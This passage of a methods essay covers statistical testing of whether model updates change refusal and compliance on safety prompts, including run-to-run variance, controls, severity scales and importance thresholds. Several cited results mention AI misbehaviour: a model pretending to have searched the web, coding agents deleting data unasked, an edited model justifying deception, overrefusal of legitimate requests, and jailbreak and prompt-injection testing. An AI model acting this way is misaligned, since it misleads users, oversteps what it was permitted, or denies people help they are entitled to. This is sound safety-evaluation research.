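standard error = √( V/M + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (MK) )

where V is the variance of the true changes between wordings. Suppose the rates are about 10% before the update and 20% after, and the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings. With 300 draws per version, the standard error is about 9 points for 3 wordings with 100 draws each, 4 points for 30 wordings with 10 draws each, and 3 points for 300 wordings with one draw each. For a conclusion about the request, it is better to add wordings than draws. The analysis should treat each wording's change as one observation, because pooling all the draws into one Fisher's test would ignore the differences between wordings.

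It makes sense to report a change on the exact prompt separately from a change across its paraphrases. If thousands of people are copying the exact prompt from a website, a change on that prompt matters even if no paraphrase shows it.

### Changes that no label records

A model can refuse as often as before but stop mentioning a crisis line, or comply as often but give more detailed instructions. Neither change would affect the compliance rate. Testers can look for such changes by comparing the full text of the responses.

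Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a permutation test for this. It uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two versions on one prompt, the tester would

1. draw the same number of responses from each version, say 20, and embed them all;
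2. calculate the similarity of every pair of old responses (190 pairs) and of every old response with every new one (400 pairs);
3. measure how much these two sets of similarities differ;
4. shuffle the 40 responses, split them into two groups of 20, and repeat steps 2 and 3; and
5. do this many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The tester has to shuffle the responses rather than the similarities, because each response appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.013. The smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 prompts would take at least 19,999 shuffles.

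The size of the difference means little without the shuffles for comparison. In an experiment that added "Act as a doctor" and similar roles to a medical question, the measured differences for GPT-4 ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, and the doctor role's difference of 0.22 was not significant. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt the same and compared several models with GPT-4. Only two gave significantly different responses. The others almost certainly have different output distributions from GPT-4 too, so the test probably used too few draws to detect this. The results also depended on the embedding model.

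A related test can detect changes across a small group of prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, compared the average embeddings of two batches of responses to five questions, shuffling responses only within each question. They simulated an update by changing the system prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a Christian. Over seven experiments, the test flagged 444 of 454 changed system prompts and 5 of 196 unchanged ones, a false alarm rate of 2.6%, which is below the 5% the test allows.

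But average embeddings are poorly suited to detecting rare failures. If a model goes from always refusing to complying 5% of the time, the average moves only one twentieth of the way from a typical refusal to a typical harmful answer. Counting compliant responses would usually detect that change better.

### Harmless changes of style

The permutation test checks whether the two versions' responses come from the same distribution, and almost any update changes that distribution. Suppose the old version always refuses with "I can't help with that" and the new one with "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to assist". Neither version complies, but the test would still give a very small p-value because embeddings also reflect tone, length and format.

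Style alone is often enough to tell models apart. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, distinguished between older OpenAI models using simple features of their writing, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. An embedding can miss a dangerous change, since two sets of instructions that differ in a single quantity will have nearly identical embeddings even if only one works. A significant result is a good reason to read the responses, but it doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

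### Describing the difference in words

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate some of this reading. They group similar prompts and have both models respond to them. GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ. A judge model then receives that description and one response to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the response, the judge scores how well it fits the description of the first model, from 0 to 100.

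If the description is useful, responses from the first model should get higher scores. The researchers measure this by the probability that a random response from the first model outscores one from the second, which would be 0.5 if the scores were guesses. They keep only descriptions that do significantly better than chance after controlling the false discovery rate at 5%.

To check the method, a Gemini model was secretly told to adopt one of 36 personas, such as an agreeable one, and compared with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description.

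They then studied three real changes to Llama models. One was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, another had ten facts edited directly in its weights, and a third was trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values | Unfinished sentences | Questions about misconceptions |
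|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 0.7 of 15 |

A weaker test does not explain the Harry Potter model's low numbers, because each of its descriptions was tested on 400 responses, compared with 200 for the edited model and 120 for the reasoning model. The descriptions that passed still separated the Harry Potter model from the original only slightly better than chance, with an average probability of 0.59 on the unfinished sentences.

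The edited model had the most surprising side effects. It often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts involved Tirana, Albania's capital. It also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test of yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

A description that passes may still be partly wrong. In one description, the original Llama model wandered off topic and sometimes endorsed problematic statements, while the reasoning model worked step by step and stressed ethical limits. The scoring model could have relied on the step-by-step style alone, so the description could have passed even if its claims about ethics were wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions often mix tone, style and content, and that the method may miss rare failures because it examines typical responses. A tester who cares about one claim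 in a description can turn it into a separate label, such as "endorses harm", and compare how often it applies to each version's responses.

The method could be adapted to a single prompt by writing the description from one batch of sampled responses and testing it on another. The result would support a conclusion only about the prompt's exact wording. Testing the description on responses to paraphrases would show whether the difference extends to the same request in other wordings.

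## Separating the effect of an update from the luck of one training run

Sampling thousands of responses could show how the original Llama and the checkpoint fine-tuned on Alpaca differ on the bank-robbery request, but not whether fine-tuning on Alpaca again, with the examples in another order, would produce the same difference.

Most researchers who studied BERT, an early Google language model, had used a single released checkpoint, so nobody could tell how much of what they found came from BERT's design and how much from chance in one training run. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues separated claims about an artifact (one trained model) from claims about the procedure that made it, which includes the training data and the architecture. They then trained 25 more copies of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

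A checkpoint claim is that the new checkpoint complies with a prompt more often than the old one. A procedure claim is that the update tends to raise compliance with that prompt. If the new checkpoint is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, one run is enough to show causation in a narrow sense, because nothing except that run changed the weights. But the result of a run depends on both the training recipe, including the data, and chance details such as the order of the examples. A company that finds a harmful change needs to know which caused it, because it has to fix the data if the data is responsible, whereas training again may be enough if the order is.

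### Draws within runs

If a developer could repeat an update endlessly, the resulting checkpoints would have slightly different compliance rates on any given prompt. The procedure's rate is the average of these, and the between-run standard deviation measures how far individual checkpoints typically fall from it. To estimate the procedure's rate, a tester trains R runs, takes K draws from each and averages the results. The variance of this estimate is

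variance = run variance / R + average sampling variance / (R × K)

The run variance is the square of the between-run standard deviation. The average sampling variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the runs. Extra draws reduce only the sampling part, whereas extra runs reduce both.

The table shows the standard error when the procedure's rate is 30% and the between-run standard deviation is 0.10 (10 percentage points). The between-run variance is then 0.01 and the average sampling variance is 0.20.

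| Runs | Draws per run | Total draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |

With only one training run, a thousand draws still leave an error of about 10 percentage points, which the tester can't detect because all the draws come from the same checkpoint. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is correct for that checkpoint but about seven times too small for the training procedure, because it leaves out the variation between runs.

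The analysis should therefore treat each run as one observation. Suppose five runs of an update raise compliance with a prompt by 12, 3, 25, 8 and 17 points. The average rise is 13 points, and the standard deviation of the five rises is 8.5. The 95% interval is

13 ± 2.776 × 8.5 / √5

or about 2 to 24 points. The multiplier is larger than 1.96 because five runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses the same interval to compare refusal rates after training on two kinds of labels, with five pairs of runs that share a seed. If the tester had stopped after the first three runs in the example, the multiplier would have been 4.303 and the interval −14 to 41 points. Pooling a thousand draws per version from each of the five runs would give an interval of about 12 to 14 points, which is far too confident.

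Differences between observed rates also include sampling noise. If five checkpoints have observed rates near 30% with a standard deviation of 12 points, but each rate comes from 20 draws, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a between-run standard deviation of about 6 points.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points and there are many draws from each run, detecting an average rise of 20 points with 80% power takes about five runs, and detecting a rise of 10 points takes about ten.

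### How much results vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their two small models on Alpaca and on a similar dataset called Dolly. They trained each combination five times with different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Each checkpoint's harmfulness score was the share of the 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. The score varied most across seeds for a Llama model after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

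These scores came from sampled responses, so part of the gap is sampling noise. With one response to each of 440 requests, a score near 0.78 has a standard error of at most 2 points, and five such scores would typically span less than 5 points from sampling noise alone. Random differences between training runs probably explain much of the rest, although the widest gap among many comparisons is always partly due to chance. All the fine-tuned models were still much more harmful than the original ones. The five runs are therefore good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals, but any one of them would have given a poor estimate of how much.

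Averages over 440 requests can hide larger differences on single prompts. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found such differences on ordinary language tasks in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds each and compared every pair of runs. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Across the tasks, agreement between runs ranged from 68% to 98%.

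On a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90% but say that two runs were both correct on only 52% of items. These figures can't both be right, because two runs that are each correct 90% of the time must both be correct on at least 80% of items. The yes-or-no questions show the same pattern without this inconsistency.

A larger experiment on BERT shows how easy it is to mistake the luck of a run for the effect of a change. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues trained BERT in five sizes, with ten pretraining seeds per size and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretrained model. One model of the largest size did worse than one of the second-largest on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two models of the same size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed also disagreed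 on about 8% of items.

Zhong and colleagues therefore defined an item's accuracy as the share of runs that get it right. To estimate how much difference luck alone would produce, they compared two groups of models, each containing half of the small models and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups came from luck. After allowing for this difference, they found that the largest BERT was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Using Fisher's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the same ten pretrained models per size, they could establish a decline on only 1.9% of items.

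This method works like Xu and Wu's shuffling test, but it shuffles whole models, each from its own training run, instead of individual answers. A tester has to shuffle models to find out whether two training procedures differ, because shuffling answers can only show that two checkpoints differ.

### Refusals in 150 small models

Neither of those studies involved refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals to individual prompts vary between training runs. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each, using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 training datasets. They gave every model the same post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice from each pretrained model, with the examples in a different order each time, to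 produce 150 models.

The researchers then drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts worded to get around refusals. A judge model labeled the responses, and a model's score on a prompt was the share of its responses that were not refusals. The researchers correlated pairs of models' scores across the prompts to see whether the two models tend to answer the same ones.

Sampling noise lowers such a correlation. Even if two models had identical output distributions, the scores from 20 draws would differ by chance, so the correlation would be below 1. The noise in one model's scores is unrelated to the noise in the other's. It therefore adds nothing to what the two sets of scores share, but it does increase the spread of each set. This gives

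observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, divides the observed correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability by correlating its odd-numbered draws with its even-numbered ones, much as Cacioli did with random halves. The reliabilities were about 0.945 for twelve models pretrained on their main data collection. Dividing by 0.945 raises the correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models that shared a pretraining run, and from 0.767 to about 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs.

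The researchers post-trained those twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how the graphics chips divided the work. This tested the correction, because the old and new versions should have been almost identical. Their corrected correlation was 0.9999.

Averaged over all 25 data collections, the corrected correlations were

- 0.984 between two models with the same pretraining run but different post-training seeds;
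- 0.811 between two models with the same pretraining data but different pretraining seeds; and
- 0.779 between two models with different pretraining data.

Changing the order of the post-training examples hardly affected which prompts a model answered, while repeating pretraining affected it a lot. Human labels on responses from four of the models showed the same difference, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to have caused it.

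Fixing the pretraining seed did not prevent this variation. The researchers pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, data and starting weights. After post-training, the three models had a corrected correlation of 0.844 with one another, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds. Tiny differences in arithmetic had made such runs diverge at the first training step, and the differences grew over the rest of training. A developer who retrains with the recorded seed therefore can't count on getting the same model.

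The variance formula needs the size of the differences in percentage points, which a correlation doesn't provide. Chang and colleagues also estimated how much each source of luck adds to the variation in a single model's scores. Their estimates, combined with the spread of scores they report for the main collection, imply that a prompt's rate typically differs from its average by about 14 points because of the pretraining run and about 4 points because of the order of post-training examples. For comparison, sampling only 20 responses adds an error of about 9 points. These are averages over many prompts, so the variation on any one prompt could be much larger or smaller.

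Models also differed in how often they answered harmful prompts overall, which a correlation does not measure. The overall rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. As a result, when the researchers compared two data collections using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the collections in the opposite order from the averages of all the models.

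Repeating only the last stage of training doesn't average out the random variation from earlier stages. Estimating a data collection's overall rate from one pretrained model with four post-training runs gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Using two pretrained models with one post-training run each reduces it to 2.4 points.

### Why a correlation of 0.984 can go with a carry-over of 75%

Chang and colleagues also picked out the prompts that a model answered in at least nine of ten draws. The sister model, with the same pretraining run but a different post-training seed, reached that rate on only 75% of those prompts. This seems hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.984.

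The cutoff explains most of it. A prompt passes only if at least 18 of its 20 draws give the answer. A prompt with a true rate of exactly 90% passes only 68% of the time, so the same model would often fail on a second try. A prompt with a true rate of 85% still passes 40% of the time, so some of the selected prompts will have passed by luck. The 75%, unlike the 0.984, has not been corrected for this sampling noise.

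If true rates across prompts follow a beta distribution with the average and spread that Chang and colleagues report for the main collection, an unchanged model would pass the cutoff again about 81% of the time. Sampling noise would then account for roughly 19 of the 25 points by which the sister models fall short of 100%. The remaining 6 points or so would come from small real differences, which can easily move a prompt across the cutoff.

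In 240,825 comparisons of a prompt across two sister models, only one showed a large reversal, from at least 90% answered to at most 10%. Between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, such reversals happened about 2 times in 1,000, and only 61% of the selected prompts passed the cutoff on the other model.

A tester should compare the rates rather than count the prompts that cross a cutoff. If a cutoff is necessary, a same-model comparison will show how many prompts cross it by chance.

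### How far these results reach

Chang and colleagues found that the gaps between the correlations were similar at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but they did not test larger models. They cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 chip-hours, which is why few people do this. Today's leading models are much larger and have more elaborate safety training, so the 14-point and 4-point figures may not apply to them.

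Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, offer some evidence from larger models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. They then measured 32 biases in decision-making, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, and the fine-tuning seed added only a little variation. The experiment didn't measure refusals, and it can't show how much of the difference between the pretrained models was luck, because they also had different designs and training data.

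Post-training seeds sometimes matter much more than they did for Chang and colleagues. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned checkpoints from the same recipe differed by as much as 26 points in overall harmful compliance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports results from two seeds for each of three safety recipes on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in refusals of harmless ones. Developers therefore can't reuse a between-run standard deviation from another project, just as testers can't reuse a noise level measured elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents.

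Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that an update with new safety data can change a model's behavior far more than another seed would. They kept the pretrained models from their main collection but replaced the safety examples used in post-training with the same number from other public sources. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.558, compared with about 0.98 after reordering the examples, and the share of harmful prompts answered fell from 49% to 25%. Nearly all of the extra disagreement was on prompts from one source, probably because the original safety examples included training prompts from that source.

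### What a developer with one run can claim

After a single training run, a developer can say that the new checkpoint complies with a request in 30% of draws, up from 5%, but not that the new training data raises compliance with it by 25 points.

One run does prove, however, that the procedure can produce such a change. If the developer chose the prompt in advance, the run is also weak evidence about how often this happens, because if fewer than 5% of runs produced such a rise, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing one. A developer who found the prompt by searching through a thousand can't use this argument.

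Suppose an update has no average effect on any of 1,000 prompts, but each prompt's rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a single run, about 23 prompts will rise by at least 20 points. With enough draws, all 23 would pass a statistical test, and fresh draws would confirm them, because the checkpoint really has changed on those prompts. In another run, most of the 23 would move back toward their old rates, and different prompts would show large rises. The developer therefore needs a fresh run to guard against a lucky one, since fresh draws only guard against lucky sampling. The developer also needs at least a rough estimate of the between-run standard deviation, because if it were 4 points, almost no prompts would rise that much by chance.

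### Control runs

The most direct way to estimate how much results vary between runs of the same recipe is to repeat the update with another seed and change nothing else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats this repeat as the control condition of an experiment. In that project, training added about twice as much variation as the usual error bar showed. Repeating the update measures the variation in a training procedure, just as comparing a model with itself measures the variation in a single checkpoint's results.

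Repeating training runs can also show that an apparent effect was luck. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in an image-evaluation contest, first trained a model once at each of several dataset sizes. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 items seemed to lower the error score by 0.014. With three new seeds, the score changed by −0.001, +0.005 and −0.001, so the original improvement had come mostly from one lucky run.

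Retraining with another seed does not show which part of the update caused a change. Fine-tuning on almost any data might weaken refusals a little. To check for this, the developer can train the old checkpoint on the same number of neutral examples with the same settings and see whether the change still appears. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses matched harmless datasets in this way to isolate the effects of 13 training sets on eight open-weight models.

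To create neutral training data, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers with five seeds. The resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on the original human-written Dolly answers or the original Alpaca answers. Most of the damage therefore came from what the model learned from the original answers rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

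A neutral control can also change the estimated size of an effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested whether training a model to give shorter, plainer answers made it more willing to answer social questions that the given information could not settle, where it should have answered "unknown". Three runs trained on the new style raised the rate of answering by an average of 0.8 points compared with the original model. Three control runs, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, lowered the rate by an average of 1.5 points. Measured against the controls, the new style raised the rate by 2.3 points, almost three times the increase measured against the original model.

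All three style runs scored higher than all three controls, but with three runs on each side, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10. Getting below 0.05 takes a fourth run on each side. Using the same seeds for the update and the control may help if a seed that raises compliance in one tends to raise it in the other, because some of the luck cancels when the scores are subtracted. Sellam and colleagues recommend this pairing when both versions start from the same pretrained checkpoint.

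Training the extra models usually takes much more compute than testing them. Chang and colleagues used about 30 chip-hours to post-train one model and about 1.9 to generate and judge roughly 125,000 responses. One more run therefore took as much compute as about two million responses. At that ratio, a tester should take several hundred draws per prompt from every run and use the rest of the compute for more runs. Repeating the pretraining of one of these small models took about 745 chip-hours, so control runs are much more practical for a developer who changes only the post-training than for one who pretrains a new model from scratch.

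If there are several training runs, the developer may want to release the checkpoint that gave the fewest harmful answers. This is reasonable if the tester then measures that checkpoint again with new draws, as they would for a flagged prompt.

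## Setting an importance threshold for a safety prompt

Someone has to decide whether a change on one prompt is large enough to matter, no matter how precisely a tester measures it. In medicine, patients make that judgment, but a model has no stake in its compliance rate. The person who asked for dangerous instructions may be pleased to get them, and the people those instructions endanger are not in the conversation.

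Nobody seems to have published a validated anchor for a single safety prompt, meaning evidence that a rise of a given size corresponds to an outside judgment or outcome that people agree is important. Developers and researchers instead use human ratings, severity scales, expected numbers of harmful responses, and policy limits. Most of their examples apply these to averages over many prompts.

### Blind ratings of old and new responses

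In the closest equivalent of a clinical anchor study, raters would compare a batch of responses from each version, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one batch is worse and by how much. After many comparisons, the tester could find the rise in compliance at which raters usually begin to answer "slightly worse". The raters could be specialists in the subject, such as clinicians for prompts about self-harm.

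OpenAI has also had experts rate responses in mental health conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found reductions of 39% to 52% compared with GPT-4o. These ratings measure how much a model has improved. To serve as an anchor, they would also have to show the smallest difference the experts would have considered important.

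Raters can't judge rare failures from small batches. If an update raises the compliance rate from 1% to 3%, a batch of 20 responses from the new version has a 54% chance of containing no compliant responses. The tester could tell the raters both rates, but they would then be judging numbers instead of responses, and few people have a settled opinion about the difference between 1% and 3%.

Users' preferences are another possible basis for the threshold. OpenAI tested a feature that helps ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without it. A result like this is reasonable evidence that a safety feature hasn't made ordinary conversations worse. Users' preferences would be a poor way to judge answers to harmful requests, because a user who wants to hurt someone will prefer the more helpful answer.

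### Severity scales

A severity scale separates how bad a response is from how often it occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4 for misbehavior by coding agents. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. On 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

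The definition of level 3 resembles a patient's judgment, but an automated monitor applied it, not a group of users. It also fits agents that exceed their instructions better than it fits harmful requests, where the user wants the harmful action. A scale for harmful requests would have to refer to the people at risk, or to how much a response helps someone cause harm.

Compliance rates count mild and severe responses the same, as Fraser and colleagues found for hate speech. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, down from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the drop came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded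 strictly, and flagged many responses for containing procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

Setting a single threshold on a severity scale requires deciding how many mild responses are as bad as one severe response. Suppose the old version gives a vague, level 1 answer in 10% of draws, and the new one gives a detailed, level 3 answer in 4%. The new version is better if every answer counts equally, but four times as bad if a level 3 answer counts ten times as much as a level 1 answer. The level numbers only give the order of severity, not how much worse one level is than another. It is simpler to set a separate limit for each level, with a very low one for the most severe.

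### Expected harmful responses in use

A developer can also convert a change in compliance into the number of additional harmful responses it would cause:

additional harmful responses per day = rise in compliance rate × relevant requests per day

If the rate of harmful responses rises by 0.1 percentage points and people send a million relevant requests a day, the model will give 1,000 more harmful responses every day. The developer can set a threshold by dividing the largest acceptable daily increase in harmful responses by the number of daily requests. If the limit is 10 additional responses and people send 10,000 requests, the threshold is again 0.1 percentage points. By the standard formula, detecting a rise of that size from 1% would take about 163,000 draws per version. The clinical dispute over thresholds smaller than the measurement error therefore applies here too. Peipert and colleagues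 would discard such a threshold, but a tester can often reduce the error by taking more draws, though perhaps not that many.

For a determined user, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in repeated tries may matter more. At a compliance rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 3%, it is about 78%, so a two-point rise roughly doubles the user's chance of success. The same rise from 50% to 52% makes almost no difference, because the user would almost certainly have succeeded anyway. OpenAI reports some results this way. On tests that hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading, Astra's estimated chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor.

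When people phrase a request in many ways, each wording has its own rate of harmful responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance of at least one harmful response as 1 minus the product of each query's probability of not producing one. Much of the risk often comes from the few wordings with the highest rates, which a small test may not include. To estimate the highest rates among a larger number of queries, they plotted the ten highest rates from a test on a scale where these should lie near a straight line, then extended the line. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a threshold based on one could also be off by a factor of ten.

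Most developers don't know how often people send a particular request. OpenAI says conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania are hard to detect and measure. It estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show such signs, and one specific request would be even rarer.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, stop after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. This way, they don't have to guess what people will ask. They use the share of bad responses to predict the rate after release, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and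 the real rate was 35.2. They also warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

The result also depends on where people use the model. Fable 5.1 gave a smaller share of harmless responses than Opus 5, by 1.67 percentage points, when developers' software called the models without a system prompt. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, its share was 0.99 points higher. If real harmful requests resembled the test, the new model would give more harmful responses overall only if more than about 37% of those requests came without a system prompt.

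Counting additional harmful responses treats them all as equal unless the developer weights them by severity. A limit on the count also lets a company with few users release a much less safe model than a company with many, if both are allowed ten additional harmful responses a day. A limit on the rate of harmful responses would prevent this.

### Limits set by policy

Company policy staff, regulators or legislators can also set a threshold directly, without asking raters or estimating traffic. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter rules on sexual content and eating disorders when it believes a user is under 18. In Anthropic's new tests of influence operations, partial help toward a harmful goal counts as harmful. These rules define which responses are unacceptable, but a threshold must also specify how large an increase in such responses is too much.

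*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) sets its margin at 2 percentage points, the smallest difference its researchers thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, for accuracy, and notes that this is the smallest margin its paired comparison can show. That makes the margin practical, but it doesn't show that a smaller loss would be harmless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known level of noise, rather than a round number. A margin based on noise has the same weakness as medicine's shortcuts based on the spread of scores.

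A company that wants to release a model may set too lenient a policy limit, especially if it can choose the limit after seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, applied a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known. All five comparisons fell within the margin, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible.

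No run of refusals, however long, can show that a model meets a policy of "no harmful responses at all", even though that may sound like the safest policy.

For a single dangerous prompt, the most defensible choice is probably a policy limit informed by the other three methods. Specialists would read sample responses and rate their severity, the developer would estimate how many people might send the request, and someone not responsible for the release date would set the limit before testing. The limit would still be a judgment call, but others could examine the reasons for it.

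### Different thresholds for different prompts and directions

A 5-point rise in the rate of unsafe answers might be tolerable on a request for song lyrics but not on a request for nerve agent instructions. The starting rate also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* points out that 2 points mean something different when a model gives safe answers 98% of the time than when it does so 70% of the time. A drop from 98% to 96% doubles the number of unsafe answers, while a drop from 70% to 68% raises it by about 7%.

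Thresholds should also depend on the direction of the change. On a harmful prompt, a small rise in compliance may justify delaying a release, while a fall of the same size is welcome. A developer who wants to advertise the fall as an improvement still needs a threshold for that claim, but it can differ from the threshold for a rise.

On harmless prompts, refusing does the harm. A model that refused everything would never comply with a dangerous request, but it would be useless. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one testing company found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all its questions on biology and cybersecurity, and another group saw it refuse about 35% of long tasks.

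Thresholds for overrefusal are just as informal. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* calls this "importantly worse" but acceptable, partly because users can often talk the model out of a mistaken refusal. At a million such requests a day, the increase would mean 1,800 more refusals daily. Whether that is too many depends on the harm to users, which could range from inconvenience when the question is about homework to death when it is about a drug overdose.

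The developer should test harmful and harmless prompts separately, with a separate limit for each type. A combined score would let fewer refusals of harmless requests offset more help with dangerous ones, using a weighting that nobody has justified.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show safety

Suppose the old version complies with a prompt in 0 of 20 draws and the new one in 3 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.23, so the difference is not significant. But Newcombe's 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 36. The test has not shown that the update is safe, because 20 draws per version are too few to rule out a rise that large.

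Developers' reports sometimes lead readers to mistake a statistically insignificant decline for no decline. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% (± 6) of conversations without a system prompt, compared with 89% (± 5) for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error of recent models. If these are independent 95% margins, the difference has a margin of √(6² + 5²), or about 8 points, so the true change could be anything from a 3-point improvement to a 13-point decline. OpenAI similarly says that Astra's decline on image requests involving hate "is not statistically significant". Both statements are correct, but someone deciding on a release also needs to know how large a decline the data can rule out.

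A non-inferiority test addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least the importance threshold, and the tester has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. To pass, the whole 95% interval for the rise in compliance has to lie below the threshold. If both versions comply in 5 of 100 draws and the threshold is 2 points, the new version fails because the interval extends to about 6 points. At the same rates, passing would take a little over 900 draws per version.

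An equivalence test also requires that the rate has not fallen by too much. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large rise and the other to rule out a large fall. If each test uses a 5% error rate, the versions pass when the 90% interval lies between the two limits. A non-inferiority test is normally enough for a harmful prompt, since a large fall in compliance is no reason to reject an update. An equivalence test makes more sense when a developer claims that a change, such as compressing a model, leaves its behavior the same.

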